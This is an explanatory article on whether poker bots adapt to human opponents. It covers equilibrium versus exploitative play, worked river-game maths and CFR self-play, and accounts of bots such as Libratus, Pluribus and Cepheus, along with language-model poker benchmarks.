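# Do poker bots adapt to their human opponents, and how can one tell?

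## What balanced play and opponent modelling are

Poker bots are computer programs that play poker against people or one another. Some use a single strategy against everybody, mixing strong hands and bluffs in proportions that leave an opponent nothing to gain from knowing the strategy. Players call this balanced play, or GTO, for "game theory optimal". Other bots estimate how a particular opponent plays and adjust to profit from that opponent's mistakes, which players call exploitative play. Both kinds bluff and win money from weak players, so someone playing against a bot may not be able to tell which kind it is.

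### Hold'em between two players

Most poker research concerns Texas hold'em, and much of it the heads-up (two-player) form. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and players count their winnings in big blinds. Each player receives two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in three steps: three cards together (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). There are four rounds of betting, one before the flop and one after each step. A player who faces no bet may bet or check, which means passing without putting in money. A player who faces a bet may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise it. When one player folds, the other takes the pot without showing any cards. If neither has folded by the end of the river betting, the hand goes to a showdown, where both players show their cards and the best five-card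 hand out of the seven available wins. In limit hold'em the size of every bet is fixed, while in no-limit hold'em players may bet all the money they have on the table.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) defines a strategy in game theory as a probability for every available action in every situation that the player can tell apart from others. This is much more detailed than a style such as "aggressive". In poker, *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) explains, such a situation consists of the player's own private cards, the shared cards so far and all the betting so far. Heads-up limit hold'em has about 319 trillion of these situations. They don't include who the opponent is or what happened in earlier hands.

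The probabilities can be between 0 and 1. A strategy might be to bet a certain hand one time in three and check it otherwise, so a player who follows it will play the same cards differently on different nights without having changed strategy. Game theorists call this mixing.

The best response to a strategy is whatever strategy wins most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With two players, this means each strategy is a best response to the other. A strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses, relative to equilibrium, when the opponent plays a best response to it. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, and a balanced strategy in real poker is one whose exploitability is close to zero.

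### A river game that can be checked by hand

Suppose two players have reached the river with 1 unit in the pot. The bettor holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one the other half, and knows which. The caller knows these odds but not the bettor's cards, and holds a hand that beats only the worthless one, such as a pair of kings against either aces or queens. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand wins the pot, or bet exactly 1, in which case the caller can call or fold. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for any pot, any bet and any share of strong hands in *The Endgame in Poker*.

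The payoffs here include only money won or lost from this point on, and the pot belongs to neither player yet. With the unbeatable hand, the bettor earns 1 by checking, 1 by betting if the caller folds, and 2 by betting if the caller calls. With the worthless hand, the bettor earns 0 by checking, earns 1 with a successful bluff, and loses 1 if the bluff is called. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, the size of the pot.

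The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand, because betting it never earns less than checking and sometimes earns more. How often to bluff with the worthless hand depends on the caller's odds. Calling risks 1 to win 2 (the pot and the bluff). If the bettor makes one bluff for every two bets with the strong hand, then over three such bets the caller wins 2 once and loses 1 twice, for a total of zero, the same as folding. Since strong and worthless hands are equally common, this ratio means bluffing with half of the worthless hands.

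The same reasoning, applied to the bettor's payoffs, gives the caller's frequency. If the caller calls half the time, a bluff wins 1 as often as it loses 1, so it earns 0 on average, the same as a check. Neither player can do better by changing their frequency while the other's stays the same, so these frequencies form an equilibrium. Ferguson and Ferguson call this reasoning the indifference principle, in which each player mixes actions in the proportion that makes the other's options earn the same on average.

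The value of the game is now simple to add up. Against a caller who always folds, the balanced bettor collects 1 with the strong hands (half the deals) and 1 with the bluffs (a quarter), and gets nothing from the remaining quarter, for a total of 0.75. Against a caller who always calls, the strong hands earn 2 on half the deals and the bluffs lose 1 on a quarter, and the total is again 0.75. Any mixture of calling and folding gives the same figure. (Ferguson and Ferguson's formula yields 0.25, because it subtracts the half unit that the bettor had already paid into the pot.)

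The frequencies depend on the size of the bet. In *Game Theory for Humans*, a lecture at MIT, Hawrilenko says that against a bet of S times the pot, the caller should call with 1/(1+S) of the hands that beat a bluff, and the bettor should make S/(1+S) bluffs for each strong bet. For a half-pot bet, the bettor should therefore make only one bluff for every three strong bets, and the caller should call with two-thirds of the hands that beat a bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson show that balance has a limit. With a pot-sized bet, if at least two-thirds of the bettor's hands are winners, the bettor should bet every hand and the caller should always fold.

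### What a model of the opponent adds

The balanced bettor averages 0.75 against every caller, however badly the caller plays. A bettor who knew that the caller always folds would bluff with every worthless hand and win the whole pot every time, for an average of 1.0. A bettor who knew that the caller always calls would never bluff and would win 2 on half the deals, which also averages 1.0. The table gives the bettor's average for each of these plans against callers with different habits.

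| How often the caller calls | Balanced: bluff half the worthless hands | Bluff every time | Never bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Always | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The bettor should always bluff against someone who calls even slightly less than half the time, and never bluff against someone who calls even slightly more. But the profit from doing so grows gradually as the caller moves away from 50%, so a bettor who knows about a small error gains little from it. Exploitability is 0.05 for a caller who calls 40% of the time and 0.25 for one who never calls.

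Opponent modelling means estimating from play how an opponent plays, or which reply earns most against them, and choosing one's strategy accordingly. In the river game, the only number to estimate is how often the caller folds. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, began each estimate of this kind with a few imaginary past decisions, so that the first real ones would not swing it too far. With one imaginary fold and one imaginary call, a caller who then folds to eight bets out of ten gets an estimated folding rate of 9 in 12, or 75%, and the bettor should bluff every time. This is far harder in hold'em, because there are vastly more numbers to estimate and, as Southey and colleagues point out, the modeller doesn't see the cards of an opponent who folds.

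The estimate can also go out of date. If the caller who always folded starts to call every bet, the bettor who bluffs every time earns 0.5. A bettor who never bluffs also earns 0.5 if the caller who always called starts to fold. Both results are 0.25 below the balanced result, a loss as large as the bettor's earlier gain from using the model. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that, except in certain restricted forms, moving away from equilibrium to exploit an opponent exposes a player to exploitation, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

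### Why a fixed strategy still wins money

In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, and a player who does so neither wins nor loses on average. The river game looks similar from the bettor's seat, where a balanced bettor averages 0.75 against every caller. But a balanced poker bot can do better than break even, as the caller's seat shows.

When the balanced bot is the caller, it calls half of all bets. A person with an unbeatable hand then earns 1.5 on average by betting and only 1 by checking. Each time the person checks that hand, out of timidity or to set a trap, the bot gains half a unit on average without having to detect anything about the person. A bluff earns 0 on average against this caller, and so does checking the same hand, so the person loses nothing by bluffing always or never.

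Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, distinguishes plainly bad actions from unbalanced frequencies, which make a player predictable. Folding an unbeatable hand is a bad action that costs money against any opponent who bets. Folding too often in the river game is a fault of frequency, and it costs money only if the bettor moves away from balance to exploit it. Hoehn and colleagues give an exact example from Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck and a single bet. Against an equilibrium opponent, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand with any strategy that avoids plainly bad plays, such as calling with the lowest card. To do better, the first player needs an opponent who makes mistakes and must leave equilibrium to exploit them.

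Brown and Sandholm write that an equilibrium player will win on average if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions. This is true only if "suboptimal" excludes mistakes in how often a player takes an action, like those above. The exception may matter little in a game as large as hold'em, where people have many chances to choose an action that no balanced strategy would use.

Cepheus, the near-equilibrium strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed for heads-up limit hold'em, shows how much this is worth in practice. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb/hand, where one mbb is a thousandth of a big blind. At that rate, someone who played the best response to it for twelve hours a day over seventy years would still have a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind. Cepheus won 169.9 mbb/hand over about 3.56 million hands against visitors to a website. Most of these people never finished a single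 100-hand match, so Bowling and colleagues also looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, they used half of each player's hands to sort the players into five groups by results and measured Cepheus's winnings on the other half. Cepheus won 225 mbb/hand from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest, compared with a common benchmark of 50 for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

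The same work also shows how much less a fixed strategy can win than one tailored to its opponent. Polaris, a bot that narrowly lost a match to professionals in 2007, had an exploitability of 276 mbb/hand but lost only 26 to Cepheus. A best response would have won about ten times as much. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, attribute this kind of shortfall to equilibrium bots treating each hand as a separate encounter and ignoring what earlier hands revealed. Caen and colleagues (2026), in *StratFormer*, likewise describe these bots as playing a fixed strategy regardless of the opponent.

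### Where the guarantee stops

Equilibrium play appeals to bot designers because it guarantees that a player cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. For this to hold, according to Brown and Sandholm, the game must have two players, with one winning exactly what the other loses, and the players must alternate seats unless the seats are equally good. Seats are seldom equally good. The bettor's seat in the river game is worth 0.75 and the caller's 0.25, so two balanced players who alternate seats average 0.5 each. In heads-up limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues calculate that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. Because the guarantee applies only on average, a balanced player can still lose over a night or a month.

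The guarantee fails with three or more players, and Brown and Sandholm illustrate why with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out an equilibrium separately and take their place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced, and at least one will want to move. Two players in a game where one wins what the other loses never have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

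Equilibria for larger tables are also hard to find. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) explains that efficient algorithms exist for the two-player case, but that the multiplayer case is PPAD-hard, which strongly suggests that no efficient general method exists. It adds that exploitability has traditionally been defined only for the two-player case. A bot at a six-player table can still play one fixed strategy and win, as Brown and Sandholm's bot Pluribus did against elite professionals, but no theorem guarantees this, so the evidence has to come from its results.

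## Decide what would count as adapting

Results can show that a bot is strong, but not whether it adapts. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out in *Instrumenting Failure* that a win rate doesn't show what a player did at each decision, since poor decisions still win some hands. A usable definition of adapting therefore has to be about the bot's probabilities of choosing each action, not its winnings.

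### A strategy with two inputs

Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, writes a strategy as a function of the player's situation. Here that means what the player can see of the current hand, including the money each player has left. To ask whether a bot adapts, add a second input, the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The probability of action a is then

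σ(a | s, r)

where s is the situation and r is the record. The bot is fixed if the record makes no difference, so that σ(a | s, r) is the same for every r. It adapts if it plays at least one situation with different probabilities after two different records. The two records should be equally long. Otherwise a bot whose programmer told it to bluff more after hand 500, whoever the opponent was, would count as adapting.

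When the river bettor who estimates the caller's folding rate has a worthless hand and no record of the caller, bluffing and checking look equally good, and the bettor bluffs half the time. The bettor always bluffs if the caller has folded to eight of ten earlier bets, and never bluffs if the caller has folded to only two. The hand, the pot and the betting are the same in all three cases, so only the record changes the probability of a bluff.

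This bettor also models the opponent, which requires more than adapting. The bot must change its play in response to the opponent's tendencies, and do so to win more from them. A bot that bluffed wildly after losing a big pot would adapt without modelling its opponent. Bard distinguishes explicit modelling, which estimates how the opponent acts, from implicit modelling, which estimates only how much each of several strategies would earn against them. The river bettor could model implicitly by keeping a running score for "always bluff" and "never bluff" and following whichever was ahead, without estimating how often the opponent folds.

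The first thing to check is whether the bot receives a record of its opponent's past play, because it cannot adapt without one. Kingston and colleagues, who tested language models on small games, score adaptivity only in runs where the model has a memory. Whether the program itself changes is a poor guide, because a bot can adapt with fixed weights. StratFormer, built by Caen and colleagues, does this by reading the opponent's past behaviour. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) describes another clear example, a bot that combines a frozen base strategy with a correction that depends on the public history of earlier hands.

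Receiving a record of past hands doesn't prove that a bot uses it. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played heads-up no-limit hold'em in blocks of 100 hands. At each decision, the model received the text of all earlier hands in the block, including both players' private cards, even when someone had folded. It was told to play a balanced strategy by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. These conditions strongly favor adapting, but the published poker statistics are averages over about 180,000 hands per model. For example, GPT-5.2 folded its big blind to a raise 7.6% of the time, but this average over nine opponents can't show whether it folded the same hand more often to a cautious raiser than to a reckless one.

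A single situation in which a bot's play changes with the record is enough to show that it adapts, but testing many situations without finding a change doesn't prove that it is fixed, because it may not yet have seen a record that makes a difference. The bot in *SafeAdapt-Poker* has a limited budget for leaving its base strategy and can save it for later in the session. In Leduc hold'em, a small research version of poker, it captured 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late, compared with 63% for a version that did not plan ahead. An opponent who tested it only in the early hands could easily mistake it for a fixed bot.

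### Fixed and balanced are separate questions

"Balanced" describes what a bot's probabilities are, while "fixed" means that the record doesn't change them. Bots exist in all four combinations.

| | Aimed at balance | Aimed at beating a particular opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Pluribus (approximately balanced) | A counter-strategy computed in advance against one known opponent |
| **Changing** | Libratus, which filled gaps in its strategy overnight | Polaris in 2008, which switched strategies to counter each player |

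Pluribus is the clearest case of a bot that does not adapt, because Brown and Sandholm say it plays a fixed strategy regardless of its opponents' tendencies. They relied on this when they seated one professional with five copies of the bot. The copies did not know who they were playing, so they could not deliberately gang up on the human. With six players, Pluribus's strategy is only approximately balanced.

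A counter-strategy can also be fixed. A programmer who knows that a certain opponent always folds to a river bet can write a bot that bluffs there with every worthless hand from the first deal, without ever using the record of play. The opponent might conclude that the bot had learned their mistakes during the match, when the programmer already knew them. In large games, it is hard to avoid preparing counter-strategies in advance. Bard explains that those robust to errors in the opponent model currently take too long to compute during play.

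Libratus beat four professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in January 2017, and its strategy changed during the match. According to Brown and Sandholm (2017), each day it analysed the bet sizes the four used most in the first betting round, and overnight it computed replies to some of them. The replies were approximate equilibrium play, meant to work against anyone. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* calls these improvements universal, as opposed to opponent-specific changes made to exploit someone. Libratus therefore meets the criterion only in part. Its play depended on earlier hands, but these were pooled from all four opponents, and it did not change to punish their mistakes.

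Some of these replies are a borderline case, because Libratus computed them as if the opponent would use no other bet size. Brown and Sandholm concede that one could call this exploitative. Libratus used such a reply only if the opponent did bet that size most of the time, so for that part of its strategy it came close to modelling the opponent.

Polaris in 2008 belongs in the last cell. *AI Beats Human Poker Champions* (Johnson, 2008) quotes Michael Bowling, who supervised its programmers, as saying that Polaris identified which common strategy a person was using and switched its own strategy to counter it. It chose a different strategy against each person it played. The 2007 version did not learn, so placing a bot in the table requires knowing its version. AlphaExploitem, a more recent bot by Murgoci and colleagues, belongs with the 2008 Polaris because it reads the history of several hands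 and learns to exploit weak play.

### What looks like adapting

Bard warns that an apparent change in a player's behaviour can come from chance, from hidden information or from a real change. Chance alone can fool an attentive person. Suppose someone could see ten of the balanced bettor's worthless hands, and counted four bluffs in the first five and one in the last five. The bot would seem to have become cautious. But a bettor who always bluffs half the time will show a difference of three or more bluffs between two groups of five about 11% of the time. A person who tracks twenty such situations has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one swing like this. Random mixing does not meet the criterion for adapting because the probability of bluffing stays at one half throughout.

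Hidden cards can mislead in a different way. A person who folds to every bet never sees a bluff. If they start calling, they will see that one in three of the balanced bettor's bets is a bluff. The bot will seem to have started bluffing at that moment, even though only the person's play has changed.

Some bots re-solve, which means they compute a finer strategy during a hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the bot of that name does this at every decision, and Libratus only near the end of a hand. The computation uses the cards and betting of the current hand, which are part of the situation, so re-solving fails the criterion too. Sandholm explains that Libratus's solver also takes account of what the opponent has already lost through mistakes in the hand, which gives it more freedom in choosing a strategy. This resembles opponent modelling but still fails the criterion, because Libratus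 does not carry those mistakes over to the next hand. A long pause is not a sign of adapting either, since Pluribus takes between 1 and 33 seconds to search, depending on the situation.

Libratus also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%, so a planned bet of $1,000 could be anywhere between $920 and $1,080. Sandholm says this made Libratus difficult to play against, because the sizes changed after every hand. But Libratus drew the percentage at random, without using the record, so this was another form of mixing, which the opponent had to adjust to.

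A bot may play differently because its situation has changed rather than because it has adapted to its opponents. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven language models play twenty-hand tournaments in which every player started with $1,000. The blinds rose from $5 and $10 to $50 and $100, so $1,000 was worth 100 big blinds at the start and 10 at the end. A model's early and late play would therefore differ for reasons unrelated to its opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the chips after every hand.

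The hardest case is a program that is updated between sessions. During the 2017 match Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, said that whenever they found a weakness, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day". Sandholm explained that a supercomputer sharpened the strategy each night (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). SiliconANGLE (2017), a technology news site, mentioned speculation that the developers were altering the bot's behaviour. Whether such an update counts depends on what went into it. An improvement that would have been the same whoever was playing does not meet the criterion. Libratus's overnight replies meet it in part, for the reasons given above. If a developer studied one person's hands and rewrote the bot to beat that person, the program would be fixed within each session, but the program and developer together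 would be adapting in the full sense.

### Three claims to keep apart

A player who says a bot "adapted to me and took my money" is making three claims: that the bot changed its play, that it did so because of this player, and that the change earned it money.

Showing that the play changed requires comparing how often the bot took an action in the same situation at different times, with enough cases to rule out random mixing as the cause. The situation includes the bot's private cards. If the bot bets more often on the river across all its hands, it may only have held better cards.

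To show that a bot changed its play because of an opponent, one needs to vary its record of the opponent's play and keep the bot otherwise identical. The bot can play two opponents who behave differently, or one can take its record away and see whether the change disappears. Comparing early and late play against one person isn't enough, because an update, the size of the stacks or a timer in the program could explain the difference. Different results against different opponents aren't enough either, because a fixed strategy wins more from players who make more bad plays. This could produce a pattern like the one in *Game Arena*, where Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Kingston and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing models with and without memory. In 9 of the 13 cases they could test, memory made a model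 less likely to repeat the same action whatever the state of the game. This is evidence that memory changed the play, but not that the new play suited the opponent.

The change earned money only if the bot won more than it would have without it. Suppose a river bettor stops bluffing because it wrongly decides that a caller calls too often, when the caller in fact calls 40% of the time. The bettor still comes out well ahead of the caller, but earns 0.05 less than it would have with balanced play.

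A change in how a bot plays is easy to confuse with a change in how much it wins. The adaptability score in *Poker Arena* measures how far a model's strategy drifts and weights this by the improvement in its profits, so a low score could mean that the model never changed, or that it changed and lost money. Singla and colleagues tested winnings more directly in a separate experiment, in which they gave models their notes from the previous session and compared the results over ten paired sessions. With the notes, GPT-5.4's result improved by about 115 chips per session, while Kimi K2's fell by about 109 and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 43. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level, so the experiment leaves open whether the notes helped or hurt any of the three. Bowling named two big changes in Polaris between 2007 and its 2008 victory, the ability to learn and a basic strategy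 that was much harder to exploit, but the victory doesn't show how much each contributed.

When nobody can replay the match with the adapting switched off, Bard describes a way to estimate what another strategy would have earned from the hands already played. The method, importance sampling, weights each hand by how likely the other strategy was to play it that way, relative to the strategy actually used. Suppose the balanced bettor held 20 worthless hands and bluffed with 10, winning 1 unit eight times and losing 1 twice, for a total of 6. A bettor who always bluffs is twice as likely to make each of those bluffs, so each counts double, and the 10 checks count for nothing. The estimate for always bluffing is therefore 12 units over the 20 hands, against the balanced bettor's 6. Ten bluffs are too few for a reliable estimate, and if the bot had never bluffed, the method could not estimate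 what bluffing would have earned at all, because there would be no bluffs to reweight.

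## Read the design: bots that keep to a balanced strategy

A bot's design can show, without any analysis of its play, whether it receives the record of earlier hands that it would need to adapt. In *Science AMA Series*, a question session on Reddit, Sandholm and Brown (2017) listed what Libratus used: its own cards, the shared cards and the betting in the current hand. It did not use cards from earlier hands or keep statistics on its opponents and, by agreement with them, it did not use how long they took to act. A program with only these inputs plays the same way against everyone. But the list left out a separate program that went through the day's bets at night, so Libratus needs a closer look than the other bots in this section.

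### Computing a balanced strategy by self-play

The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A program plays a huge number of hands against itself, starting with random play. For every action in every situation, it keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions. It can calculate this even for actions it didn't take (hence "counterfactual"), because it plays both seats and has access to both strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe regret matching, the most common way of turning regrets into play. The program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and skips actions whose regret is negative.

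For example, in one update of the river game, the program is in the bettor's seat with a worthless hand. Its regrets for bluffing and checking are both zero, so it bluffs half the time. If its copy in the caller's seat currently calls 20% of bets, a bluff wins 1 four times in five and loses 1 once in five, averaging 0.6, while a check earns 0. The half-and-half mix earns 0.3. The regret for bluffing therefore rises by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the regret for checking changes by 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Only bluffing now has a positive regret, so the program will certainly bluff next time.

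Now suppose that the copy has switched to calling every bet. A bluff loses 1, and so does the program's mix, which consists entirely of bluffs. The regret for bluffing stays at 0.3. The regret for checking rises by 0 − (−1) = 1, to 0.7. On the third visit the program bluffs with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7), or 30%. (A full program also weights each update by how likely the cards and the other player's actions were to lead to the situation. That weight is the same every time here, so it drops out.)

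The strategy swings from 50% to 100% to 30% from one visit to the next, but the average over all visits, 60% so far, settles down. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm state that this average converges to an equilibrium when there are two players and one wins exactly what the other loses. In the river game, the average would approach bluffing with half of the worthless hands, the figure worked out by hand earlier.

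In self-play, the program plays only against a copy of itself, and all of this happens before the match. So a maker's statement that a bot "learned by playing against itself" is not evidence that it learns from the people it plays.

CFR made large games manageable by storing regrets for each situation instead of each whole strategy. Bowling and colleagues give the example of Leduc hold'em, which has 288 situations but more than 10⁸⁶ strategies, even counting only those that never randomize. They built their own bot, Cepheus, by running a form of CFR on the whole game of heads-up limit hold'em. To fit the game into their computers, they treated equivalent situations as the same, which cut the number from 319 trillion to about 14 trillion, and compressed the data from 262 terabytes to under 11. A cluster of 200 machines ran CFR+, a faster variant that never lets a regret fall below zero, so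 an action that did badly early on can quickly come back into use.

Even a perfect opponent would win less than 0.001 big blinds per hand against Cepheus's strategy, so Cepheus doesn't need to learn during a match.

### Simplifying a game that is too large

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ situations, too many for any computer to go through even once. Programmers solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, and use its solution as a guide. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe reducing the game to about 10¹² situations.

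The first way to shrink the game was to group similar hands. Libratus's smaller game put the 2.4 billion possible hands on the river into 1.25 million groups and treated the hands in each group alike. It didn't group hands in the first two betting rounds, where there are far fewer.

The second was to allow only some bet sizes, mostly simple fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier bots had used often. When an opponent bets any other amount, the bot has to treat it as one of the allowed sizes. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, gave an example in an interview with Pempus, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*. Libratus had prepared replies to opening bets of 2, 2.5 and 3 big blinds, so it answered a bet of 2.75 as if it were 3.

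The solution of the smaller game, called the blueprint, aims at balance but can be far from balanced in the real game. The paper on *DeepStack* reports tests of leading bots that relied on abstraction. An opponent who knew their probabilities could win more than 3,000 mbb/hand from each, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. People can find such weaknesses too. In 2015 professionals beat Claudico, the predecessor of Libratus, by 91 mbb/hand. Brown told Pempus that a large part of their margin came from exploiting its weaknesses, for example by raising whenever it just called the big blind before the flop.

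### Re-solving during the hand

Once a hand is under way, most of the game's possible situations can no longer occur, so a bot can study the remaining ones in more detail. But it can't solve them in isolation, because how often it should call a river bet depends on how many worthless hands the bettor brings to the river, and that depends on how the bettor played earlier. Older bots assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint, and an opponent can exploit this by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe. In one small version of poker it cut exploitability from 91 to 6 mbb/hand, but in another it raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

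Their safer method starts from the blueprint's estimate of what each possible opposing hand is worth from this point on. The solver works on a modified game in which the opponent can either play on or take the estimated amount and stop. The opponent would profit by playing on with any hand that a new strategy made worth more than its estimate, so the solver looks for a strategy that does this for no hand. This cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in all three small games they tried.

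Libratus re-solved the rest of the game from the turn onwards, or earlier if the rest of the hand was simple enough. It did this again after every opponent bet, using the exact amount, so it no longer had to round. In a small test game, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand with rounding and 119 with this method. Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the turn, because that method often works well in practice and needs less preparation.

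DeepStack re-solves at every decision instead of following a blueprint. Between decisions it keeps only two lists: the probability that it would have each possible hand, given its own play so far, and what the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that. The network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations that the developers had solved. DeepStack doesn't estimate which cards the opponent holds, and it doesn't need the opponent's latest action to update its lists. The paper calls its strategy "static, albeit stochastic", meaning that it chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the situation.

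Pluribus plays its blueprint in the first betting round and usually searches for a better strategy after that. The search allows for each player to continue with the blueprint or with a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus does not estimate which of these four strategies a person's play resembles. It considers all of them to avoid an unbalanced strategy that any one of them could exploit. Brown and Sandholm add that Pluribus computes what it would do with every hand it might hold before it acts with the one it has.

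### Results against people

| Bot | Opponents | Hands | Bot's average win, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (limit, heads-up) | Visitors to a website | About 3.56 million | 169.9 |
| DeepStack (no-limit, heads-up) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus (no-limit, heads-up) | 4 professionals who specialise in this game | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus (no-limit, six players) | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |
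| Five copies of Pluribus | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 |

These win rates can't be used to rank the bots, because the opponents were so different. DeepStack's 33 professionals came from 17 countries, and each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, with cash prizes for the best three. Only 11 finished. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 mbb/hand overall, and its win was statistically significant against ten of them. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals were not specialists in heads-up no-limit, though as the developers of a rival bot they had an interest in saying so.

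When Pluribus played against five professionals, every player kept the same alias for all 12 days, so the professionals could study how each opponent played, including the bot. Pluribus ignored such patterns and, as Brown and Sandholm write, "plays a fixed strategy". They explain that a bot that tries to exploit its opponents risks being exploited in return. Outside small games, existing methods for exploiting opponents also need far more hands than a person does. Pluribus won by 48 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25, which is enough to conclude that it was winning but not to estimate the margin precisely.

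It wasn't obvious beforehand that a fixed strategy could succeed at a six-player table. Brown told Pempus in 2017 that with six players it might be better to focus on exploiting the weak ones, and that people still had an edge at this.

### The Libratus match and the overnight repairs

Libratus played one-on-one against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at a casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus won 147 mbb/hand overall and beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance of the overall win at 99.98%, assuming the hands were independent.

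According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the professionals had come within $50,000 of Libratus by the end of the sixth day of the match. Every night they searched the day's hands, which Carnegie Mellon gave them, for weaknesses. Libratus seemed weak against reraises of a certain size, so they spent a day reraising with about 80% of their hands, and lost heavily. Brown told Pempus that the weakness had probably never existed and that noise in their data had misled the four. Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky. Spice and Allen reported that Libratus was $459,154 ahead by the end of the ninth day.

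Libratus had other weaknesses, but they disappeared overnight. Some of the professionals thought this was because it was playing a different style against each of them, Engadget reports, while others thought it was adjusting to them during play. McAulay said they couldn't be sure whether it was really folding less, because they didn't have the software they use online to see an opponent's statistics. The random variation in Libratus's bet sizes probably also made its play harder to read.

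During the match, a number of professional players also suspected that the researchers were changing the program by hand at night, according to the news report *AI has definitively bested humans at poker*. The researchers denied it, and Brown told Pempus that nobody had been telling the bot to reraise or fold more often. All four professionals faced the same program throughout.

Libratus's overnight repairs were automatic. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm as saying that an algorithm looked for the holes the professionals had found and had a supercomputer patch the top three each night. The holes were bet sizes missing from the blueprint. Libratus followed the blueprint in the early betting rounds, so it still had to round unfamiliar bets there.

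The algorithm ranked the missing first-round bet sizes by how often the four professionals together had used them that day and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm don't give the formula, but multiplying the two numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose the professionals opened 40 times to 2.75 big blinds and 60 times to 3.1, and the blueprint covered 2.5 and 3. The first size is 0.25 from the nearest known one and scores 10, while the second is 0.1 away and scores 6. The computer would therefore work on 2.75 first, even though the professionals used it less. By morning, any new size whose solution was accurate enough became part of the blueprint. At three sizes a night over the nineteen nights between playing days, Libratus could have added at most 57.

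The river game shows the effect of such a repair. Suppose a bot in the caller's seat has prepared only for a pot-sized bet, and a person bets 1.25 times the pot. The bot rounds this down to a pot-sized bet and calls half the time. A caller should call with 1/(1+S) of the hands that beat a bluff, so the bot should call only 44% of the time. The table shows the average result for two kinds of bettor against three possible replies.

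| Bot's reply to a bet of 1.25 times the pot | Bettor who never bluffs | Bettor who always bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Round the bet down and call 50% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Solve for the exact size and call 44% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Target the first bettor and never call | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Rounding lets the first bettor earn more than the 0.78 that this bet size is worth. Solving for the exact size prevents any bettor from doing so. Never calling would be much better against the first bettor but much worse against the second. Libratus's repairs also solve for the exact size, which is why Brown and Sandholm call them universal. Libratus worked out how to answer a bet of 2.75 big blinds from an opponent who plays well afterwards, whether or not the four professionals who made that bet did.

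Libratus learned from its opponents in the sense that their bets determined which parts of the strategy the computer worked on, but it didn't learn what mistakes they made. In one interview with Pempus, Brown said both that the algorithm let Libratus adapt to the humans' style of play and that it wasn't exploiting them. The borderline repairs described earlier assumed that the opponent would use no other bet size. For the other repairs, the computer included a standard alternative size in its calculation so that the reply wouldn't depend on that assumption.

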